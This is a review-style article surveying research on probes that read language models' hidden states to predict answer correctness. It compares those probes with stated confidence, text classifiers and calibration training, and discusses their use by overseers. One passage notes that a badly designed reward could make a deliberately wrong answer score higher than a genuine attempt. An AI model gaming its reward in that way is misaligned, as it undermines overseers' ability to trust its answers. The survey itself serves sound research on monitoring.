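In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained networks of many sizes using ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and kept the smallest of the ten most accurate. In many cases, the network they kept was a plain linear probe. A more complex design makes sense when a probe has to follow a sequence of reasoning steps, or when there are many labelled answers.

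A powerful probe's results are also harder to interpret. Hidden states encode the question and the answer, so a large enough probe could learn to check the arithmetic itself. Its success would then not be evidence that the model had a usable estimate of its own correctness.

Limiting the number of dimensions guards against this and can also improve the probe. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compressed the hidden states of 11 models before fitting probes, and the probes for every model worked best with two to eight dimensions. For GPT-2, a small, early language model, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

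Another check is to train the same probe on shuffled labels. The probe should then score about 0.5 on unseen questions, as Sarfati and colleagues' probes did. A clearly higher score suggests a leak between training and test data.

### Before any token is written

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a model's activations on the prompt to predict whether the program it was about to write would work. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote one program for each of 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and 40.1% passed. A linear probe on the activations at the last prompt token had an average AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits, with the layer chosen by nested cross-validation.

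Such a probe might only be measuring the length of the prompt. Di Cicco therefore trained a classifier on the number of prompt tokens and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.657, and three nonlinear models did no better. He then removed the length component from the hidden states. For each of the 2,560 numbers $h_j$, he fitted a straight line that predicts it from the prompt length $\ell$, and kept only the remainder:

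$$h'_j = h_j - (\alpha_j + \beta_j \ell)$$

A probe on these remainders still had an AUROC of 0.842, so prompt length explains little of the result. The correction misses any nonlinear relationship with length, and if longer prompts describe harder tasks, it also removes some real information about difficulty.

Length is only one of the simpler explanations. Di Cicco did not test how well LiveCodeBench's difficulty labels (easy, medium or hard) predict correctness, or how well a classifier trained on the words of the prompt does. He also limited each program to 1,024 tokens, so some may have failed because they were cut off, and it can be possible to tell from a prompt which tasks need long solutions.

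A probe that uses activations from before the answer gives every attempt at a task the same score, as Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) does, so it can't help choose between two programs written for the same task. It can still help decide, before the model generates an answer, whether to send the task to a stronger model.

In forecasting, most of the signal is present by the end of the prompt. Sarfati and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of about 0.76 at that point, and the probe they chose, which reads activations late in the reasoning, had 0.756. When they made a larger model from the same family answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions.

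### During the reasoning

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested how early in a reasoning trace a probe can predict whether the answer will be correct. Qwen3-8B correctly solved 85.1% of 750 easy mathematics problems and 32.1% of 750 hard ones. David trained separate linear probes on the hidden states after 4, 8, 16 and more reasoning tokens, up to 512. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was already 0.84.

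Four tokens contain hardly any reasoning, so the probe must be relying mostly on the question, although David concludes that the model assesses its own chances almost immediately. Given the two accuracy figures, a readout based only on whether a problem was in the easy or the hard set would have an AUROC of 0.77. Within the sets, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. Both are well above chance, although problems within each set still differ in difficulty.

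After 32 tokens, the figures within the sets were 0.84 and 0.76, so the first steps of the reasoning may add some information. David shows that later probes seemed to get worse because of a selection effect. Easy problems finish early and drop out of the comparison, which leaves mostly hard ones.

The baselines in this study were weak. Token-level uncertainty and the length of the text so far together had an AUROC of 0.59 after eight tokens, but every trace was cut at the same point, so length could hardly help.

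A more serious problem is that David stopped every answer at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Of the 1,500 traces, 566 reached that limit, and the accuracy figures imply about 621 wrong answers. If most of the cut-off traces counted as wrong, the probe was largely predicting whether the model would finish within the limit. Researchers would need to repeat the study with a much higher limit before treating its early signal as self-assessment.

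### Just before or after an answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, check it and then try another approach, so a trace can contain several intermediate answers. Zhang and colleagues split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the answer in each piece and compare it with the correct one. Their probes took the last layer's activations at the last token of each piece as input. The answer is already in the text by that token, so a method that reads only the text could find it too.

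The probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.03 on MATH. Its AUROC on logic puzzles was only 0.67, even though it was trained on similar puzzles.

The probe could also predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. Its accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a piece and 79% at the end. These accuracies are less informative than the AUROC because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so labeling every answer right would be about as accurate as the probe at its best.

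Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the reasoning as soon as an intermediate answer scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was up to five percentage points less accurate for the same number of tokens.

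This saving is useful, but it doesn't prove that the probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a trace. A score that only measured how easy the question was would also save tokens, by stopping early on easy questions. Comparing the probe's scores for right and wrong intermediate answers to the same question would show whether it can make this distinction, and the data already exist.

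Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, set a stricter standard in advance for a probe that reads at the end of the trace. It had to beat the best predictor that didn't use hidden states by 0.05 in AUROC. On hard mathematics problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both a 4-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A classifier using eleven features of the text scored 0.78 and 0.77, so the probe was better but missed the required margin.

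Their study also shows how much a probe's scores depend on its training. They paired wrong traces that one step had ruined with wrong traces that could still have been saved. For the larger model, the correctness probe scored the ruined trace higher in 76% of pairs. A second probe, trained partly on how often fresh continuations of a trace succeeded, scored it higher in only 40%. Both probes used the same hidden states, so neither ranking should be taken as the model's own assessment of its mistakes.

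### Predicting the spread of answers

A *semantic entropy probe* predicts how much a model's answers would vary in meaning, rather than whether one answer is correct. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Semantic Entropy Probes* to avoid sampling ten answers to every question.

Training still requires the ten samples. For each question, the researchers compute the semantic entropy of the samples and label it high or low, using the cut-off that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. They then record a hidden state from one further answer and fit a logistic regression to predict the label from it. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, or only the question if it reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

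These probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. Kossen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions, each with a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although the probe had not been trained on questions with passages. But on a set of biomedical questions, some of the probes' apparent success probably came from recognising yes-or-no questions, which allow little variation in the answers.

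Kossen and colleagues argue that entropy is a better target for a probe than correctness because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. Their probes predicted entropy more accurately than similar probes predicted correctness. But an overseer wants to know whether an answer is correct, and on familiar datasets the two kinds of probe detected wrong answers about equally well, with average differences of less than three points of AUROC. The entropy probes had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar datasets.

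Semantic entropy misses mistakes that a model repeats across samples, and even a perfect semantic entropy probe would miss them. The probe also cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because it is trained to predict the same entropy for both. Its main advantages are that it needs no correctness labels and takes almost no compute to run, but sampling ten answers still detected errors better.

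### Readable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that information about correctness can be read from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a model had to report one of about 50 possible values. When the model wrote a wrong value, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time.

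To test whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers can *steer* it, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state while the model is writing:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha w$$

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict correctness from the activations of a model with only 3 million parameters. The model was trained to combine six numbers into a target number and to backtrack from dead ends. By the end of a trace, the probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final expression would be right. But none of the directions in the activations consistently improved the model's reasoning, even when the researchers optimised them directly to make right answers more likely.

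This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model doesn't use the signal. A signal that the search has gone wrong doesn't specify the right next move, but the model could use it to decide when to backtrack. Pushing the signal towards "correct" might then only stop the model from backtracking when it should.

Steering can also change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) found this in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Steering towards "correct" made the model endorse its own answers less strongly, so the direction did affect the model, but not in the way its label suggests.

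The best evidence that a model uses an internal estimate comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), in which Gemma 3 27B reported its confidence in answers to trivia questions. Steering the hidden state at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the reported confidence, while steering one token later had no effect. Replacing the hidden state at the line break with one from a low-confidence answer also lowered the reported confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same.

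Gemma therefore seems to store an estimate right after answering and to use it when asked for its confidence. But Kumaran and colleagues found their steering directions by comparing answers with high and low stated confidence, not right and wrong answers. So a correctness probe at the same position may read information that the model never uses to produce its stated confidence.

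## Is a probe more reliable than the confidence a model states?

Probes usually predict whether a model's answer is correct better than the model's stated confidence does. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues compared the two on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, using four sets of factual questions. The models answered 1,000 questions from each set ten times and ended each reasoning trace with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.

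The linear probe takes as input the hidden state at the last token before the answer, after the reasoning ends. Xi and colleagues trained it on attempts at 10,000 TriviaQA questions, so the other three sets test it on unfamiliar questions (*out of domain*). The results for Qwen were as follows.

| Question set | Answers right | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
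| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.704 |

The probe also had better ECE and AUROC on all four sets for Ministral. Qwen's stated confidence was mostly far too high. It got about 7% of the SimpleQA questions right, and its ECE of 0.661 there implies it stated about 73% confidence on average. Newer models can be just as overconfident. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models matched texts to their authors' ages. Three scored near or below chance, with mean stated confidences between 73% and 88%.

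Labelled answers can remove part of this gap. Xi and colleagues used TriviaQA answers to fit an *isotonic regression*, which replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at about that level and keeps the scores in the same order. On TriviaQA, this lowered the ECE to 0.013, about the same as the probe's. Averaged over the other three sets, it only halved the ECE, from 0.542 to 0.274, while the probe's was 0.062. Answers given with 95% confidence are much less accurate on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA, so a correction fitted to one is wrong for the other. Rescaling also left the AUROC almost unchanged. The probe's low ECE on TriviaQA is therefore easier to reproduce than its better ranking of answers or the way its probabilities carry over to other factual questions.

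### Why the probe is poor at choosing between answers

The probe is much weaker at telling a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. On questions that Qwen got right in some attempts and wrong in others, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650, compared with 0.596 for stated confidence. The share of attempts that agreed with an answer did about as well as the probe, at 0.637, but it requires ten samples instead of one.

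This makes the probe a poor way to choose an answer. Xi and colleagues had Qwen answer each question 32 times and picked the answer with the highest probe score. On TriviaQA, that answer was right 77.8% of the time, against 77.1% for majority voting. A perfect selector would have scored 87.9%, the share of questions on which at least one of the 32 answers was right. On NQ-open, the probe did worse than voting (45.8% against 49.2%).

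This is compatible with a high overall AUROC, which hardly depends on comparisons between answers to the same question. About 7,290 of Qwen's 10,000 TriviaQA answers are right and 2,710 are wrong, which makes almost 20 million right–wrong pairs. Only 266 questions had both right and wrong answers, and ten answers to one question form at most 25 such pairs. At most 6,650 pairs, or about one in 3,000, compare answers to the same question. If the probe ordered those pairs at random, its AUROC of 0.948 would barely change.

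A probe can give every answer to a question the same score and still be perfectly calibrated, so good calibration doesn't require ranking those answers. Xi and colleagues' probe is somewhat like this, since it mostly estimates whether the model can answer a question correctly. An overseer can use it to decide which questions need a second look, but should not rely on it to pick the best of several answers.

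### Mathematics and multiple choice

When Xi and colleagues applied the TriviaQA probe to Qwen's answers on MATH-500, it still ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638 for stated confidence. But its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.398 against 0.045. Qwen got 94.4% of these answers right, so an error that large means the probe's scores were far too low. Stated confidence was well calibrated here largely because it was nearly always close to certainty and Qwen was nearly always right.

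Xi and colleagues trained a new probe for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It again did better than stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.030 against 0.085 and an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.729. They also asked each question with its options in four different orders, which separates stable answers from unstable ones.

| Qwen's answers across the four orders | Answers right | Mean stated confidence | Mean probe score |
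|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer each time | 98.7% | 0.938 | 0.909 |
| Answer changes with the order | 42.0% | 0.848 | 0.573 |
| Same wrong answer each time | 4.4% | 0.889 | 0.674 |

The probe gave higher scores to the stable mistakes than to the unstable answers, although the unstable answers were right almost ten times as often. Stated confidence has the same problem. An overseer who checked answers with the lowest probe scores first would reach many of the unstable answers before the stable mistakes.

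### Training a model to state the probe's score

A customer who sees only text cannot run a probe. Xi and colleagues therefore developed *probe-guided self-distillation*, which trains a model to state the probe's score as its own confidence. It works as follows:

1. The reasoning model writes 20 traces for each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions, and the probe scores every trace.
2. A program replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, both after the answer and wherever the model gives a confidence figure in its reasoning. Everything else stays the same, even if the answer is wrong. In one trace, the model wrongly names York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, and its confidence changes from 85 to 66.
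3. A filter picks one trace per question whose wording fits the new number, because a trace that says "definitely true" should not end with a confidence of 35. It starts with the traces closest to the question's average probe score and rejects those with conflicting confidence figures. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, rates the others for coherence, and the first to get full marks is kept.
4. The researchers fine-tune the base model, the version from before it was trained to reason, on 10,000 of these traces. For Qwen, they give the tokens of the final confidence three times the usual weight.

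The resulting model needs no probe. Its stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.113 on the three unfamiliar question sets, compared with 0.542 for the original model. The same training without replacing the confidence numbers left the ECE at 0.522, so the new numbers account for nearly all of the improvement. Giving every trace the average probe score for its question lowered the ECE slightly further, to 0.099, which makes sense if the probe distinguishes between questions much better than between attempts at the same question.

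A model can also be trained to state the share of its own sampled answers that are right. This share measures accuracy directly, and with ten samples per question it estimated the model's accuracy more closely than the probe did. But the model trained on it had an out-of-domain ECE of 0.227 and was especially overconfident on questions it almost never answered correctly. Even on training questions of this kind, its stated confidence missed its target by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.14 for the model trained on probe scores.

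Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on what the hidden state contains. The share of correct answers also varies for reasons the hidden state doesn't encode, and a model can only memorise that variation. This explanation fits the results, but Xi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved it.

A model can also learn to state useful confidence without a probe. Xi and colleagues tested ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains the final confidence directly on whether each answer was right. These are Qwen's average results on the three unfamiliar sets:

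| Readout | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, original model | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Stated confidence, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Stated confidence, trained on share of right answers | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Stated confidence, trained on probe scores | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Stated confidence, trained with ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.062 | 0.795 |

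After ConfTuner training, the stated confidence ranked answers slightly better than the probe did. This was a single run, and each trained model wrote its own answers, so small differences in AUROC mean little. When the ConfTuner-trained model stated a confidence figure during its reasoning, its final figure differed by more than 20 points in 28.0% of cases, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores. An overseer reading such a trace would have to decide which figure to believe.

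### Rewarding accurate confidence

Most reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, which subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

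$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

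The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. Even with the reward, replacing the squared error with the log loss could make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than a real attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even with the correct confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

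Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. With RLCR, the ECE was 0.03 and the AUROC was 0.69, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, against 63.0% with the ordinary reward). On six other datasets, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

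The prompt also told the RLCR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Giving the ordinary model this prompt lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

In Damani and colleagues' study, the trained stated confidence did better than a probe. A linear probe on the ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA and an ECE of 0.10. But the study probed only the final layer. Xi and colleagues found that their probes worked best about 60% to 65% of the way through the model, and that probes on layers near the end did worse on unfamiliar questions. A probe on a middle layer might therefore have performed better.

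Training with such a reward doesn't always work. When Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B, the mean stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps, while accuracy was between 69% and 81%. They had done little tuning, so the result shows only that the method can be hard to get working.

### A pre-registered failure

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, to state its confidence better. The study was *pre-registered*, meaning Cacioli filed the plan and success criteria before collecting the results. The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the confidence it was trained to state for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for ten.

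The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target confidence of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. After training, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, which counted as a failure under the pre-registered criteria.

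In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format. The model trained on the unshuffled targets nearly always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time when it said 5% and 77.1% of the time when it said 95%, so it was still overconfident at 95%. Its accuracy was again about 7.5 points below the original model's.

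Cacioli also trained six probes on the original model, with AUROCs from 0.619 to 0.837. The probe chosen in advance as the main comparison scored 0.805. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence after training was close to that but lower. This was a single run on a small model, and the successful version still needs a pre-registered replication.

The paper describes its targets as self-consistency, but they count *right* answers. That requires an answer key, while measuring agreement among samples does not. This difference probably explains why the ten-sample score had an AUROC of 0.999. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times scores zero on this measure but would get the maximum score for self-consistency. The 0.999 is therefore not evidence that an overseer could detect errors this well by sampling without an answer key.

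### What models learn about their own accuracy

A model trained to predict its own correctness may learn something other than how to recognise its mistakes. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated this with ten open-weight models. Before answering a multiple-choice question, and without any reasoning, each model predicted the probability it would give to the correct option. A linear probe produced the prediction, but the training also adjusted the model itself, as with Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK).

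On topics outside the training data, the trained predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The models' stated confidence before training had a correlation of 0.04. Yax and colleagues then checked whether the predictions followed accuracy itself or *output consistency*, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option:

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. The consistency $C$ is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. If the model puts all its probability on a wrong option, consistency is 1 but accuracy is 0, so such questions show whether a prediction tracks consistency or accuracy.

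The predictions of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency on familiar questions, but less strongly on unfamiliar ones. On arithmetic problems close to those in training, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from specialties outside the training data, they were 0.81 and 0.94. On the medical questions, the model often predicted high accuracy where it consistently chose a wrong option.

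Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science and medicine. The less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely the models' predictions followed consistency. Yax and colleagues infer that a model learns how well it does on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer could, and that on other kinds it relies on how concentrated its own beliefs are.

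The same tendency could explain why Xi and colleagues' probe gave stable mistakes higher scores than unstable answers. This matters in practice because stable mistakes can make up a sizeable share of errors. Stable mistakes accounted for 13.4% of the wrong cases in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). However, Yax and colleagues studied small models that answered without reasoning, and a long reasoning trace might reveal some of these mistakes.

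### Stated confidence is a weak opponent

A probe can easily be more reliable than an ordinary model's stated confidence because the probe is trained on labelled answers, while the model usually hasn't been trained on them to state its confidence. ConfTuner's results show that much of the difference disappears when the model gets such training.

If a probe predicts correctness better than the model's stated confidence does, the stated confidence leaves out some information about correctness. Another reader might still find that information in the reasoning trace. Xi and colleagues tested a simple classifier that used trace length, hesitations, token probability and the stated confidence. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.858, well below the probe's 0.948, but the classifier could not follow an argument or check a calculation.

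Damani and colleagues also tested a stronger text reader, a language model they fine-tuned to predict correctness from the question and the full solution. On mathematics problems, it had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.65 for their final-layer probe. A probe's advantage over stated confidence is therefore poor evidence that activations are more informative than text.

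## Does a probe beat another model reading the same reasoning?

When researchers train a probe and a text reader on the same labelled answers, the probe usually predicts correctness better, but its lead depends on how good the text reader is. A probe's AUROC can be 0.2 higher than that of a classifier that only counts words. Its lead over a fine-tuned language model can disappear or reverse, as it did in Damani and colleagues' mathematics comparison.

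A fair comparison gives the probe and the text-reading model the same labels and the same stretch of text, and puts similar effort into building each. Studies most often fail to match the effort, because researchers usually care about the probe and add the text reader as a baseline.

### A probe against BERT

Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve mathematics problems step by step. The problems came from AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), Cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises) and a collection of olympiad problems. For each model and collection, they gathered 10,000 training answers and 1,000 test answers, half of them right, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their probe was a small neural network that took the hidden state at the last token. BERT learned from the same labels but saw only the text. These are the accuracies in percent:

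| Model and problems | Probe, question only | BERT, question only | Probe, full reasoning | BERT, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0 | 53.5 | 69.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 76.4 | 69.1 | 75.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | 69.1 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 62.4 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7 | 60.1 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 71.8 | 68.8 | 75.9 | 69.6 |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 71.4 | 68.5 |

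The probe beat BERT in all twelve comparisons. Afzal and colleagues conclude that hidden states hold information about the calculation that BERT cannot get from the text. But on all three sets of Llama answers, BERT was less accurate with the question and the reasoning than with the question alone. Adding text doesn't remove the evidence in the question, so BERT was not using all the evidence in its input. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, and some reasoning traces were that long even without the question, so their endings may have been cut off.

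The probe's smallest leads, of two or three points, could be luck, because Afzal and colleagues trained a probe on each of 33 layers and seem to have picked the best by its test accuracy.

BERT's predictions did improve for Mistral's AQuA answers, and were slightly better than the probe's from 60% to 90% of the way through those traces. Mistral often wrote that the options must contain a mistake when its result matched none of them, and Afzal and colleagues suggest that BERT picked up on this wording. A result that matches no option is good evidence of an error, and anyone can see it in the text, although Afzal and colleagues treat it as a shallow cue.

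*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes a stronger claim but compares its probe with a weaker text-based predictor. The probe, applied to the hidden state after the first reasoning step, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.787. The text-based predictor scored 0.197 lower. It used TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs and gives rare words more weight. The gap doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the hidden states contain information absent from the text, because TF-IDF discards most of the word order and can barely distinguish "subtract 3 from 5" from "subtract 5 from 3". The text-based predictor also seems to have been given only the first step, while the hidden state reflects the question too, so part of the gap may come from the question's difficulty.

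### A stronger text baseline

Subhnil and colleagues compared a probe with a stronger text reader. They collected 144,000 reasoning traces from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on nearly 36,000 hard mathematics problems. Their probe was a small transformer with over 15 million parameters that read the hidden states of two layers step by step. Their text reader was a gradient-boosted classifier, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. It used eleven features, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and how long the sentences are.

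For both models, the probe's AUROC of 0.81 was only about 0.035 higher than that of another model reading the same reasoning. This was less than the 0.05 margin that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance.

This outcome depended on the choice of classifier. A logistic regression on the same eleven features of the same text scored only 0.755 and 0.738. The probe would have beaten it by 0.059 and 0.071, enough to pass the test.

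Even the stronger reader could not follow an argument or check a calculation, and Subhnil and colleagues did not fine-tune a language model on the traces. A better reader might therefore close the remaining gap. But a processing error may also have made the probe perform worse. They recorded hidden states up to 512 tokens too early, so for about half the traces, the state meant to represent the last step came from an earlier step. They did not rerun the comparison with corrected positions.

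### Which mistakes the probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues also examined what kinds of wrong answer their probe catches. They cut each wrong trace at many points and had the model continue from each point, usually 8 or 16 times. The share of continuations that reached the right answer estimates $V_t$, the chance of success from step $t$. The best chance at that step or any later one in the trace is

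$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

They count a trace as lost from the first step at which $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less. This gives three types of failure:

- In a *capability gap*, the trace is lost before the reasoning starts. The model almost never reaches the right answer from any point in it.
- In a *near miss*, the trace is never lost. Even from its last steps, another attempt would sometimes succeed.
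- In a *single-step loss*, which the paper calls a PIT, the model can still succeed until one particular step, such as a sign error, and almost never after it.

The probe misses a wrong answer if it gives that answer at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Failure type | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Probe's miss rate, 4B | Probe's miss rate, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
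| Single-step loss | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

These rates look surprisingly bad for a well-calibrated probe with an AUROC of 0.81, but about 83% of the larger model's traces were right, so a calibrated probe seldom gives an answer less than a 50% chance of being right. An overseer could catch more mistakes by raising the cut-off, but would also flag more right answers.

A higher cut-off would not remove the difference between the types, because the probe tends to rank single-step losses above near misses. This is possibly because the model works through the wrong branch after a sign error as smoothly as it would the right one, but may still be undecided at the end of a near miss. If so, another model that judged the reasoning by its hedges would probably have the same weakness, while one that redid the algebra could find the sign error. Subhnil and colleagues did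 not measure the text baseline's miss rates by type, so their study can't show whether it shares the probe's weakness.

The type matters to an overseer because a capability gap calls for a stronger model, while a single-step loss calls for a new attempt from before the bad step. To distinguish the two, Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on *transcoder* activations. A transcoder is a separate network that approximates part of a layer using a very large number of features, few of which are active at once. For the larger model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best of twelve baselines that didn't use hidden states, so it met the 0.05 margin. Its lead for the smaller model was 0.049, just short of the margin. The same classifier on ordinary hidden states did worse than the baselines for both models. The baselines included the text of the trace, but again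 no fine-tuned language model.

### Finding the step that ruined a trace

For single-step losses, Subhnil and colleagues also tried to locate the bad step. Their baseline looks only at the number of steps $L$ in the trace:

$$t = \text{round}\bigl(f \cdot (L-1)\bigr)$$

They fitted the fraction $f$ on other problems. For example, if $f$ is 0.75, the rule picks step 15 in a 21-step trace. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the true step.

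On 2,289 traces from the smaller model, this rule was correct 46.9% of the time. A probe that read the whole trace and was trained to identify the bad step was correct 46.3% of the time, and it did worse than the rule in all ten training runs. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimates the chance of success at each step. It was correct 42.9% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

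The length rule is hard to beat because bad steps tend to come late in the trace. Their median position is about 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. The labels are also noisy, because the researchers tested only about every second step, with few continuations each, so the step they marked may not be where the reasoning went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues think this noise is the main problem. The misplaced hidden states may also have hurt the results.

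The hidden states may still contain the location of the bad step. The probe and the rule disagreed on about a third of the traces, and each was right about equally often. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training set-ups. The result therefore shows only that these probes are not yet useful for finding the bad step.

### When the answer is already in the text

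A probe that seems to predict success may only be checking an answer the model has already written. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found this problem in an earlier version of the same work. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is *looped*, meaning it runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. It answered synthetic logic questions that give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

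The original probe read everything before the line that begins "FINAL ANSWER". On 680 questions its AUROC was 0.763, compared with 0.652 for surface features such as length and token probabilities. But models often state their conclusion in the reasoning and then repeat it on the last line. In an audit of 1,557 answers, the correct conclusion already appeared in the text the probe read for 871 (56%), although Kirin had described the probe's output as a prediction made before the answer.

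The test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, had two further flaws. To hide the answer, Kirin had cut off the text where the correct number first appeared, or at the final-answer line if that came first. Where the text ended therefore depended on whether the model had found the correct number, which is almost what the probe had to predict. The model was also limited to 224 tokens per answer. When Kirin generated 2,400 new answers with a limit of 448 tokens, 747 of them were right but would have been marked wrong under the old procedure. With such labels, a probe can score well by predicting which answers will reach the token limit.

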